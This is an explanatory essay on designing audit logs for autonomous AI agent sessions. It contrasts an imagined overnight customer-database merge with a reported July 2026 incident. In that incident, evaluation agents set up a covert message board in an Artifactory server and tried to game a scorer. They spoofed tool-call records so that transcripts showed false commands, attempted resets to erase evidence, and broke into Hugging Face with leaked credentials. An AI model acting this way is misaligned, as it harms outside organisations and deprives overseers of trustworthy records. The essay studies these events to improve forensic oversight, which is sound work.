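# Audit logs of autonomous AI agent sessions: what to record, and how to keep recording when no person is present

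## What an agent session is and what its log must be able to answer

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. It may search files, query a database, run commands, send email or start further agents. An audit log of its activity is a record that someone other than the operator can later use to establish what happened. Investigators of ordinary software can often read the program to work out what it must have done, but this mostly doesn't work for agents. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the disk traces of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They could not make it behave identically from run to run, even when they fixed every variable under their control. The same request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit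 to a text file. Repeating an unrecorded run therefore cannot be relied on to show what happened in it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kainan and Hershman, 2026, *Agentic process evidence*), and outside reviewers afterwards depended on records of the agents' activity.

### An overnight example

Suppose a sales manager opens an agent at 18:00 and types, "Merge the duplicate customer records and fix the postcodes by morning." She watches for ten minutes, sees activity that looks sensible, and goes home. The firm is imaginary, but the software works the way current products do.

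*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what text the model receives, which tools it may call, where state is stored and when execution may stop. One harness in the *Harness Engineering* sample has about 100 lines of code, but a harness can have as many as a million. Nearly everything that passes between the model and the world goes through the harness, so it is the obvious place to record and also the place where one omission loses the most information.

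By 02:10 the agent has run its loop a few hundred times. The next pass follows the pattern that Bolin describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent by one of its engineers. The harness assembles an input for the model from the system prompt (standing instructions from the vendor or the firm), a list of available tools, the manager's request, the calls and results so far, and any memory (notes from earlier sessions). The harness has to load the memory because a new session otherwise starts blank. It sends the input to the provider's servers, where the model writes a chain of thought, text in which it reasons before acting, and then a tool call, which is a request that the harness run something. This call asks for a database command that merges any two customers with the same surname and postcode.

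The harness checks the command against its permission rules, runs it through a service account (a login for software rather than a person) and gets back "4,112 rows updated". It adds that line to the input and calls the model again. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that also checks the length of the accumulated text after each tool result. If the text has grown past a threshold, the harness replaces it with something shorter, which engineers call compaction. The turn ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes an ordinary message.

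At 03:00 the agent hands the postcodes to a sub-agent, another agent that it starts to do part of the task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sub-agents run within the same session and report only to the agent that started them, so the manager would not hear from them without asking.

All of this is one session. Kainan and Hershman use "session" to mean one agent run or conversation. For an investigator, a session is better defined as running from the first instruction to the last effect of the last action. If the agent stops at 05:00 after scheduling an email to the merged customers for 09:00, that email is part of the session.

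Each party to the 02:10 step has different information about it. The model receives the text that the harness assembled and has no direct access to the database. The harness has the input, the call and the result, but only as much of the reasoning as the provider returns. In Codex, that is a summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The provider has the prompt and the reasoning, but only the line that came back from the database. The database records a command from a service account, but not its purpose. At 08:30, the manager reads, "I merged the duplicates and corrected the postcodes."

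### Debugging logs, traces, transcripts and audit logs

A firm that runs this agent probably has logs, but it may mean any of several things by the word. A debugging log contains the lines a program writes about its own running, such as connections, errors, and the start and end of each tool. A trace arranges the same run as a tree of timed operations, each linked to the one that started it, so that an engineer can find the slow or expensive part. A transcript is the harness's ordered record of the session's inputs, reasoning, calls and results. An audit log may contain all of that, but it differs from the others in who controls it.

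| Record | Who writes it | Who can alter it | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging log | The program itself | The operator; the program may also delete old files | A developer hunting a fault |
| Trace | Instruments that developers add to the harness | Whoever runs the tracing service | Engineers who watch speed, cost and errors |
| Transcript | The harness | The user, and any agent that can write to the folder | The user, and the agent when it resumes work |
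| Audit log | A process outside the agent's control | Ideally nobody, without leaving a mark | An investigator, auditor or injured party |

Even a detailed transcript may fall short as an audit log if the agent can edit it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the program writes each message, tool use and result to a plaintext file in the user's own folder so that users can rewind, resume and branch sessions. An agent that runs commands with the user's rights could edit that file unless a sandbox stops it. A second record can help reveal such edits. In OpenClaw, tool calls appear in both the transcript and the debugging log, and Gruber and Hilgert treat a call that is in the log but missing from the transcript as a possible sign of tampering.

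Some teams also ask the agent to keep a log of its own work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a coding agent that was told to update a session file with its completed work, its technical choices and the files it had touched. Such a file is useful for review and for carrying long tasks across sessions, but an investigator should weigh it as the agent's own account.

### What an investigator asks

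At 09:15 a customer named Novak complains. He and his brother, who have the same surname and postcode, now share a single account, and one has received the other's invoice. Someone has to find out how this happened. The chat history (the manager's messages and the replies on her screen) explains very little of it, though it is the record most people would open.

| Question | What the chat history gives | What would answer it |
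|---|---|---|
| What was the agent told? | The manager's one sentence | Also the system prompt, memory and instruction files as they stood that night |
| What did it see? | Nothing | The exact input to the model at 02:10 |
| What did it decide, and why? | At most an account after the fact | Reasoning text from the time of the call |
| What actually ran? | The word "merged" | The command, its arguments and its result |
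| Under whose authority? | The manager's name | The service account, its permissions and who granted them |
| What changed? | A claim of success | The customer rows before and after |
| Who was present? | The time of her last message | A note of who was watching or on call |

Even a full transcript can mislabel who wrote a message to the agent. Codex labels some messages that no user typed, such as the description of the working folder, as coming from the user. OpenClaw labels a parent agent's instructions as "user" in the sub-agent's transcript. An investigator who found "treat same surname and postcode as a duplicate" under that label could blame the manager for an instruction that the parent agent wrote.

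It is even harder to establish what the agent saw. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not keep the exact input it assembled for the model. They could approximate it by replaying the agent's reads and edits from the transcript, but that method misses any changes a person made directly to the files, and the files may have changed again before the investigator arrives. Investigators need the input to work out what was at fault. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, distinguish failures of observation, understanding, decision and action, and describe a coding agent that leaves a bug in place because the harness never showed it all the error messages. Without the input, nobody can tell whether the overnight agent ignored a warning about relatives at one address or never received it.

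An agent's actions alone are not enough to establish why it made a decision. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe two hypothetical runs of an agent that diagnoses database faults. The agent makes identical calls in both, including a check of a network component. In one run it makes that check because it is working through every layer in order, and in the other because it noticed a telling fragment in an error message. Reasoning text can separate the two cases, although the model generates that text too, and it may not accurately describe how the decision was made.

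A tool call is only a request. The harness may refuse it, or the command may fail halfway. OpenClaw's transcript pairs each call with its result through a shared identifier and an error flag, so a reader can usually tell what happened. But if the command starts a script, the transcript may show only one line, however much the script does. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, found that most logging tools record from inside the harness, while a smaller group records at the boundary, where calls leave for the network or the operating system. Boundary recorders catch activity that the harness misses but capture less information about which agent did it and why. Few tools record in both places.

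The same review found that existing logs cover inputs, outputs and timings well, but that permissions and reasoning are among the things they record least consistently. This is a problem because disputes are often about authority. Vispute and Kadam propose a record for each investigation that names the team that delegated the task, the policy that delegated the authority, and the scope of the permission, which in their example is read-only access to one team's monitoring data. The overnight firm would want equivalent details, since the manager may have had the right to correct a postcode but not to merge two people's accounts.

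A log entry such as "4,112 rows updated" records how many rows changed but not what they contained before, which is why Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it. Software teams' version history shows exactly what changed, but Kainan and Hershman complain that it cannot show which session made the change, or with which model and tools. An investigator needs to be able to trace a session to the changes it made, and a change back to the session that made it.

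Whether a person was present gets the least attention of all. Kainan and Hershman's record requires an accountable owner and can also list reviewers, but naming an owner doesn't show that the owner was present. OpenClaw's history of scheduled jobs at least lets an investigator find activity that no user message immediately preceded. The lack of a message suggests that no one was present but doesn't prove it.

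### Attended and unattended sessions

A session is attended while a person is watching it or could answer a question from the agent, and unattended otherwise. Anthropic describes agentic coding as work that continues while you "watch, redirect, or step away". The software is the same in all three cases, so a session can become unattended without any event that the harness would detect, as the manager's did at 18:10 when she picked up her coat.

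When she left, the session lost a source of evidence as well as a supervisor. Vispute and Kadam call the human operator of a supervised assistant "the implicit audit trail", because that person watches the reasoning, checks the output and can later reconstruct decisions from memory. Memory is poor evidence, but after 18:10 the only evidence is what the machines recorded.

Whether a person is available to respond matters as much as whether one is watching. OpenClaw can hold a risky tool call until a person approves it. A call held at 02:10 would wait until morning, so anyone who wants the job finished overnight has to approve commands in advance, before anyone has seen them. Other sessions start without a person. The prototype in *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) is meant to start automatically, review a person's behavioural data,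 adjust phone reminders and save a log of its decisions and reasons, all without manual interaction. Logging is therefore technically possible with no person present, but users can edit the file that specifies what this agent records, and its evaluation used one author's own data.

### Missing, false and unread records

The inquiry into the Novak accounts can fail because the record is missing, because it is false, or because nobody read it while it could still have helped. These problems need largely different remedies, though people tend to call them all "bad logging".

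A coverage gap is activity that took place but is missing from the log, and a long, busy log can have one as easily as a short log can. The missing record may never have existed. Gruber and Hilgert compare their findings with an earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for multi-agent systems. That study recovered no structured records of tool calls and no reasoning, partly because AutoGen's developers had deprecated its runtime logging and partly because the investigators had not looked for those kinds of evidence. A record can also be made and later deleted. OpenClaw deletes debugging logs older than 24 hours when its logger next starts, so if the merge happened on a Friday night and someone restarts the assistant on Monday, Friday's log is deleted before anyone has asked for it.

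A false record is worse in one respect, because it stops people from looking further. Vispute and Kadam give an example from their own deployment: the agent reported a search in the region Montreal, but the call it actually sent named Ashburn. A reader would find this error by comparing the report with an independent copy of the call, not by reading the report more closely. A cryptographic signature doesn't help by itself, because a signed log that wrongly records Montreal would still pass signature verification. Kainan and Hershman state that a valid signature shows who produced a record and that it has not changed since, but not that the record is complete or that its claims are true.

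The overnight transcript may instead be complete and accurate, but go unread. At 02:11, say, the agent notes in its chain of thought that 4,112 merged rows is far more than the 300 or so duplicates it had counted earlier, and carries on. The invoices go out at 06:00. Anyone reading the transcript in those four hours could have restored the table from a backup, but nobody opens the file until Novak complains. The firm needed someone reading the transcript overnight, or an alarm to wake someone, and better capture would not have helped. Gruber and Hilgert see this risk in the design of such assistants, where tool calls may run without confirmation, side effects go unnoticed, and trust comes to depend on auditing the session afterwards rather than watching it. They argue this from how the software works and do not document a case.

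## What the records of the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident held and lacked

Some records of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were missing, others were false, and others went unread. Outside investigators have described these problems in unusual detail. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and how far the records support that account. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information.

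### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and others on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks have no solution of the intended kind, and OpenAI's agents had to find this out for themselves.

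Agents with impossible tasks looked for workarounds. Their sandboxes all fetched software packages through a shared server running Artifactory, and late on July 8 one agent began leaving messages there as folder names. About 1,200 agents came to use this message board. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it.

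On July 10 an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed on the internet. The next day agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, and about 700 took part in the attack. Early on July 12 a large fraction of them stopped running, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. It announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says in its technical report that it detected the suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it with Hugging Face on July 20.

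### What the investigators received

The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. The transcripts contained the agents' raw chains of thought, and many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). The board copy held about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, because an agent could share a file only by splitting it across hundreds or thousands of folder names. Together, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

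The board became one of the best records of the incident, though nobody had designed it as a log, because Artifactory kept the folders that agents created. It was much more useful alongside the transcripts. An entry on the board shows what an agent told the others, and the transcripts can show who wrote it, who read it and what they did next. When the investigators had only a small set of transcripts, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a phase of a joint project. With a fuller set, they found that it was an agent's name.

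The investigators did not receive that fuller set until their third visit, in mid-August. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was more likely to find agents that attacked than agents that saw the board and did something else. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the board's address, and found 1,196. This search could still miss an agent that communicated only by other means. The investigators could ask for data but could not query OpenAI's systems, so on some points they had to rely on what the company told them.

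The investigators had little evidence from before July 7. Agents had been leaving each other notes on Artifactory since May. After an outage in early July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the earlier notes, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, so the notes may survive. The investigators saw one transcript from before the switch and otherwise relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from June 26 to July 6.

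### Gaps in the transcripts

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, although some agents ran for days. OpenAI told the investigators that it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct the missing times. It did retrieve exact times for 20 tool calls, which suggests that its systems held at least some of them. The investigators estimated the rest and used the 20 known times to check their method.

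The estimates were good enough to chart activity hour by hour, but they are less useful for establishing which of two agents acted first when both acted within a minute of each other. Some agents seem to have put the time in their messages. For example, the investigators date one announcement to 21:13 UTC, and its text contains the string "OS2113". These notes are a poor substitute for timestamps recorded by the harness.

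Container resets caused a different kind of loss. An agent's container sometimes reverted to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's own memory of that period. Its messages on the unauthorised board remained. Resets were enough of a nuisance that agents posted more than 1,500 automated entries to track them, so the board may hold evidence of when the official record lost data.

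Some agents tried to trigger a reset to remove evidence that they had seen the flag. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any had succeeded by July 13, but they acknowledge that a successful attempt could have erased the evidence of it. They are still fairly confident that none succeeded, because the board records so many failures.

An unknown share of the transcripts also end too early. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, and by early that day all eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the main coordinators were gone. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. Because some endings were missing, they could say little about how agents finally tried to cheat when they submitted their work. Without a closing entry that gives the reason a transcript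 ends, a reader cannot tell whether the agent stopped or only the recording did.

The investigators traced a random sample of board messages back to the transcripts and estimated that their set included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. The transcripts contained only a bit over 90 percent of it. The difference is activity by known agents that their own transcripts omit. This matters little for describing how hundreds of agents behaved, but someone who needed to know what one agent did in a particular hour might well find that hour missing.

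### Messages outside the main board

The copy of the board covered only one part of Artifactory. Agents also left messages in another part of its cache, in the descriptive fields attached to stored items, and in the names of nonexistent web pages, which Artifactory saved when an agent requested the pages. The first board of this run used the web-page method and was active about five hours before the main one. OpenAI estimates that the copy captured at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication that went through Artifactory. The investigators' understanding was consistent with that figure, but they did not check it carefully.

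The estimate also leaves out anything that bypassed Artifactory, such as files that agents shared on an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a post sponsored by a security vendor, describes 544 files in two public repositories that agents used for storage. The uploads span about eight and a half hours on July 11 and 12. Wijk and colleagues judged from their scans of the transcripts that such channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication. That is plausible, but the transcripts were incomplete, and the judgment depends on agents having mentioned the channels in them.

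The investigators could not read all of the messages they did have. They identified at least 5,855 files on the board and could decode 4,489 of them, but they ran or inspected far fewer. Many of the files they could not decode had been damaged or only partly transferred.

The board also may not have been intact when OpenAI copied it on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran Artifactory, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators saw attempts to do this in earlier transcripts, but none that worked. They consider it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board, but they could not rule it out, and they had no transcripts from July 19 to check.

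### Tool calls that did not show what ran

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the set, the investigators found tool calls that did not match what had happened. Agents had developed a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one case, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The transcripts show steps the agents took to set up the deception, but after that point a reader cannot assume that the recorded commands are the ones that ran.

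As far as the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about the false entries was always about deceiving the automated scorer, never people. OpenAI was not running a scorer that read transcripts, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had computed. The false entries still ended up in the evidence, so a log can become unreliable even when no agent is trying to mislead an auditor.

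Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small test and easy to spot. They looked for subtler alterations, and for agents that had altered many calls in pursuit of some larger goal, and found neither. The AI model they used to scan the transcripts missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher than 7 percent. They also concede that good enough tampering would leave nothing to find, but argue that if agents had progressed all the way from crude tests to perfect concealment, some intermediate attempts should be visible.

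This argument is reasonable, but it rests on what one would expect to see. An independent record of what the machines executed would have been a more direct check, but neither of the investigators' two main datasets was one.

The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer that read it would have seen everything. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Another remarked in its chain of thought that the substitution had worked. In these transcripts, an agent's own words about a command could help show that the harness's record of it was false, although an investigator would normally trust the record over the agent's words.

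### What the reasoning explained

The agents' reasoning changed the explanation of why they attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which did not have it, sensibly inferred that the agents had come to steal the test solutions, since they had gone for datasets whose names suggested a connection to the benchmark. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to know how the scorer worked, and hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show them. A stolen answer would have been of limited use, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they had a method of computing the flag.

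An agent that was one of the main organisers on the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might help supply the programs that agents had to attack, in which case agents could swap in easier ones. It assigned others to look for a connection, and they found none. In a log of actions alone, that search would look like an ordinary intruder mapping a network. According to SC Media's post, the files that the agents left in public also contain nothing that distinguishes their tools from those of an attacker with much broader aims.

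The reasoning also shows that the agents recognised the attack as wrong and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the others on the board. It records decisions not to act as well. One agent had set up a script to report on the scorer after its own run ended, then deleted it minutes before submitting. A list of its commands would show only that it created and deleted the script, while its chain of thought shows it weighing the chance that the script would spoil the agent's result against how little the others stood to learn.

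These findings call for some caution because the investigators read only a small part of the reasoning themselves. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so their summaries may be too charitable.

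GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents involved. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. The conclusion about motive is still better supported than Hugging Face's inference, because it is based on what agents wrote as they worked and fits what they posted on the board.

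### Hugging Face's own reconstruction

Hugging Face, the victim, initially did not know who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, refers to more than 17,000 recorded events and states that the company did not know which model had caused them. The company first tried to analyse the events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines.

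Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a fuller account published on July 27, reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Most of the detail comes from the agents' logs rather than Hugging Face's own. The agents had taken over a sandbox belonging to a customer of another company and used it as their base. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while it was fighting off the intrusion. It rebuilt the actions from those logs and then matched them with records from its own platform.

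noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a secondary account, gives 3,779 actions for July 9 and 1,135 for July 10. Those 4,914 actions are over a quarter of the total, and most of them probably left little trace in Hugging Face's own logs, because the agents did not break into its production systems until July 11. That was the busiest day, with 7,677 actions, which matches the peak that the METR and Redwood investigators found on the message board.

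Hugging Face recovered the sandbox logs by luck, since nobody had arranged for it to have them. The logs also had limits; the summary refers throughout to "the agent", while the transcripts and the board show about 700 agents dividing up the work.

| Record | What it could establish alone | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform logs | That an automated intruder had entered, and what it reached | Who ran the agents, on which model, and why they came |
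| Agent logs from the outside sandbox | Many of the commands sent from that base | The agents' reasoning, and what they did elsewhere |
| OpenAI's transcripts | Each agent's reasoning and recorded tool calls | Exact times, wiped periods, and much of the effect on Hugging Face |
| Copy of the message board | What agents told one another there | Whether it was true, and what they exchanged by other routes |
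| Files in public repositories | Tools and stolen data that agents stored there | The purpose of the attack |

For several days neither company could tell from its own records that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI had the transcripts but had not connected them to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that after the announcement of July 16 OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected it. On July 20 OpenAI asked for help in revoking some Hugging Face credentials that its internal investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and that reply led OpenAI to realise, before anyone had compared the logs, that the two companies were looking at the same incident.

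The published accounts are not fully independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, and the METR and Redwood investigators took some technical details of the attack from the two companies. The accounts also differ in places. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while OpenAI says an agent found 14 that day. The two counts may cover different things, but neither account explains the difference.

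### Reasoning that nobody read in time

While the attack on Hugging Face was still going on, OpenAI's transcripts were recording the agents' plans for it. Someone reading them on July 11 could have warned Hugging Face that day. But OpenAI acknowledges that these evaluation runs lacked the automatic review systems it uses in production. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the models' full capabilities.

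OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement of its tools, made after the event. Wijk and colleagues did not test the claim, but they think the hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. If OpenAI is right, it already had tools that could catch the attack but was not using them on research runs, where a highly persistent model was working with fewer restrictions than it would have for any customer. OpenAI now plans more monitoring of chains of thought.

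However, more monitoring might not have been enough. On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it.

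## What to record: the contents of a session log

OpenAI's transcripts of the July attack had both gaps and false entries. A designer can avoid many of these problems by deciding in advance what the log will contain and which component will supply each part. The sales manager's overnight database job is an example simple enough to work through in full.

### The fields, in the order a session produces them

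The first entry should identify the agent, the model, the harness and the configuration, since a change to any of them can change what the agent does. For the model, it should record both the name the harness requested and the version that answered, because a harness often requests a model by a general name and the provider chooses the dated version. In Kainan and Hershman's example, the harness requests "claude-opus-4-8" and gets the version dated 1 July 2026. Their session log has a field for each value, though both are optional. Ezell and colleagues also want settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies, and a history of changes to the harness, so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced the fault.

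*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format whose opening record lists the enabled tools and gives a hash of the configuration. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes whenever the data changes. Matching hashes can show that two sessions ran with the same settings, but not what the settings were, so the firm must also keep the configuration files.

The log should next record the full instruction and the person or system that gave it. The harness should work out the source from how the text arrived (a keyboard, a schedule, another agent), because transcripts sometimes label text as "user" when no user typed it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent,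 and the customer ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Unless the log includes the instruction given at each handover, the customer cannot tell which of the three companies to ask for a refund.

Permissions need their own entries because they can change while the agent is running. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a record for every change, with the old permissions, the new ones and the event that caused the change. In their example, a user's approval extends an agent's access to a calendar from reading to writing. An investigator can establish what the agent was allowed to do at any moment by replaying these records in order. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what reports on attacked agents should contain. It recommends also recording the identity behind each call, since an agent may act with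 a user's own rights or through a separate account with different ones. It also recommends that the log distinguish the tools an agent could have used from those it did use, and the autonomy its designers intended from the autonomy it had in practice.

The log should hold the exact input to every model call, after the harness has assembled and, if necessary, shortened it. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that manipulated input may exist only briefly. If a web page contains a hidden instruction when the agent reads it at 02:00 and the attacker removes it at 02:05, the copy in the log may be the only one left. For outside data they accept a version number, but they want a full copy if no version exists or if the agent can change the data. Consecutive inputs in a session are often nearly identical, so a recorder can save space by storing each piece of text once and logging the order in which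 the harness combined the pieces. The log should also include the model's reasoning, its memory and its messages to other agents.

The log entry for each tool call needs three parts: the call the model requested, the action actually carried out, and the result returned. Ezell and colleagues would add the tool's version and any instructions the agent received for using it. Those instructions can cause a fault, and an attacker can hide commands in them.

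The log should also record approvals, refusals and errors. For an approval, it should show who gave it and what text was on that person's screen. Refusals are useful because they show what the agent tried to do. Sharif's format has codes for the reason, such as a missing permission or a revoked identity. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want a record of actions that should have gone to a person for approval but did not. That is harder, because software that failed to ask for approval is unlikely to log the failure, so a reviewer would often have to add the entry afterwards.

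Side effects include anything the session leaves behind, such as changed rows, new accounts, scheduled jobs and programs that are still running. Some are hard to find in a transcript. Ezell and colleagues mention web-browsing agents whose logs consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

The log should also show every start, stop and restart. Sharif's format ends a session with a closing record that gives the number of records and the duration. If the agent stops without writing one, a monitoring system should write the closing record and mark the session as failed. After a crash, the agent must insert an error record where the gap is. In the overnight example, the closing record should also list the email the agent has scheduled for 09:00.

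Finally, the log should record whether a person was present. Sharif's format can show that a schedule started a session or that a person overrode an action, but it has no field for whether anyone was watching. A harness can record when a person last typed, who would have received an approval request, and whether a user was still connected, although a connection does not prove that anyone was looking at the screen.

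### A complete record of the 02:10 merge

The record below is for the command that merged the Novak brothers' accounts. The identifiers and details are invented. The last column shows which component supplies each value.

| Field | Value | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A-932 | Recorder |
| Task | T-77 | Recorder |
| Session; parent session | A; none | Harness |
| Caused by | A-931, the model call that produced this request | Harness |
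| Agent; harness; configuration | crm-assistant 3.2; version 1.18.4; hash c41f…, with files in store | Harness |
| Model requested; model that answered | model-x; model-x, version of 20 January 2026 | Harness; provider |
| Acting for | Sales manager, whose instruction is in record A-1 | Harness |
| Account used | crm-batch | Harness; database |
| Permission | Read and write on the customer table, granted by the IT administrator on 3 February | Access system |
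| Requested | 11 February 2026, 02:10:07.412 UTC: merge_customers, matching on surname and postcode | Harness |
| Approval | Allowed under a standing rule for customer-table changes, which the manager accepted at 18:04 | Harness |
| Executed | 02:10:07.455 to 02:10:09.870: merge_customers, matching on surname and postcode; database log entry 88213 | Database |
| Returned | "4,112 rows updated"; no error | Harness |
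| Changed | 4,112 customer rows, with copies from before and after in store | Database |
| Person present | No user connected since 18:10; nobody on call | Harness |

The firm can answer most of its questions about Novak's complaint from this record. The matching rule shows why the merge combined two brothers' records at one address, and the firm can use the saved rows to separate them again. The manager accepted a general rule at 18:04, about eight hours before the merge command existed, so nobody approved the merge itself. The record does not include the reason for choosing the matching rule. An investigator would look for that in A-931, which holds the model's input and any reasoning the provider returned.

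The recorder should write every item up to and including the approval before the command runs, and the rest afterwards. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif's August 2026 version requires a record before and after any action that changes outside data. A log written only afterwards cannot prove that anyone or anything checked the command first. If the machine crashes during the merge, the part written beforehand still shows what the agent was about to do.

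### How the record connects to the sub-agent's records

At 03:00 the agent starts a sub-agent to correct the postcodes. All the records below have the task identifier T-77.

| Record | Time | Session | Parent session | Caused by | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | 18:00 | A | none | none | The manager gives the instruction |
| A-932 | 02:10 | A | none | A-931 | The agent merges the accounts |
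| A-1107 | 03:00 | A | none | A-1106 | The agent starts session B for the postcodes |
| B-1 | 03:00 | B | A | A-1107 | The sub-agent receives its instruction from the agent |
| B-14 | 03:02 | B | A | B-13 | The sub-agent changes a postcode |

If a customer complains about a wrong postcode, an investigator can start at B-14 and follow the "caused by" column back through B-1 and A-1107 to the manager's sentence. Someone who starts with the manager's request can search for T-77 and find everything that followed from it.

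The parent session's log and the sub-agent's log must each identify the other session. Sharif's format requires the parent's record of the handover to name the new session, although its list of handover fields has no place for that name. The first record of the new session must leave its own parent field empty, so an investigator who has only the sub-agent's log would struggle to find the agent that started it. Kainan and Hershman provide this link with an optional field for the parent session.

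"Parent" also has a different meaning in each format, which matters to designers who combine them. In Sharif's format, a record's parent is the previous record in the same session, while in Kühlewind and Birkholz's it is the event that led to the recorded event. If a harness runs three tool calls at once, all three have the same cause, but each has a different record before it.

### Why one component should not record both the request and the action

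What an agent requests and what a system does can differ even without deception. Suppose a database takes 40 seconds to complete a merge, but the harness stops waiting after 30. The harness records a timeout and the agent tries again. The harness's log then shows one failure and one success, but the database has run the merge twice.

In a worked example in the March 2026 version of Sharif's draft, a payment agent checks a sanctions list, approves a transfer of £500 and calls the payment tool. The log has separate records for the sanctions check's call and response, but only one record for the payment. The payment record is stamped with the time the call began, but it is marked "success" and includes the call's duration, so it must have been completed after the call ended. It doesn't show whether the payment service confirmed the transfer or the tool merely returned without an error. The August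 version adds a field for whether a record was written before, during or after the action.

Writing both a "before" and an "after" record is an improvement, but the harness is still the only source for both. If an agent has found a way to make the harness log a false command, as some did in July, the second record may repeat the error. The "executed" part should come from a component that handled the action, such as the operating system for a command on the agent's own machine, or a network gateway or the receiving service for a request to another machine.

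Each of these components can record only part of what happened. A gateway can log a request's destination, time and size, but it can log the contents only if it can decrypt them. A database can log the command it received and the rows it changed, but it may attribute them only to a shared service account. Kühlewind and Birkholz address this by having the user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep separate records. The service logs the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. The agent's access token, the credential it presents to the service, can include the task identifier and the chain of people and agents behind the request, and the service can copy these details into its log. Without them, an investigator has to match records by account and time, which fails if two agents use the same account at the same moment.

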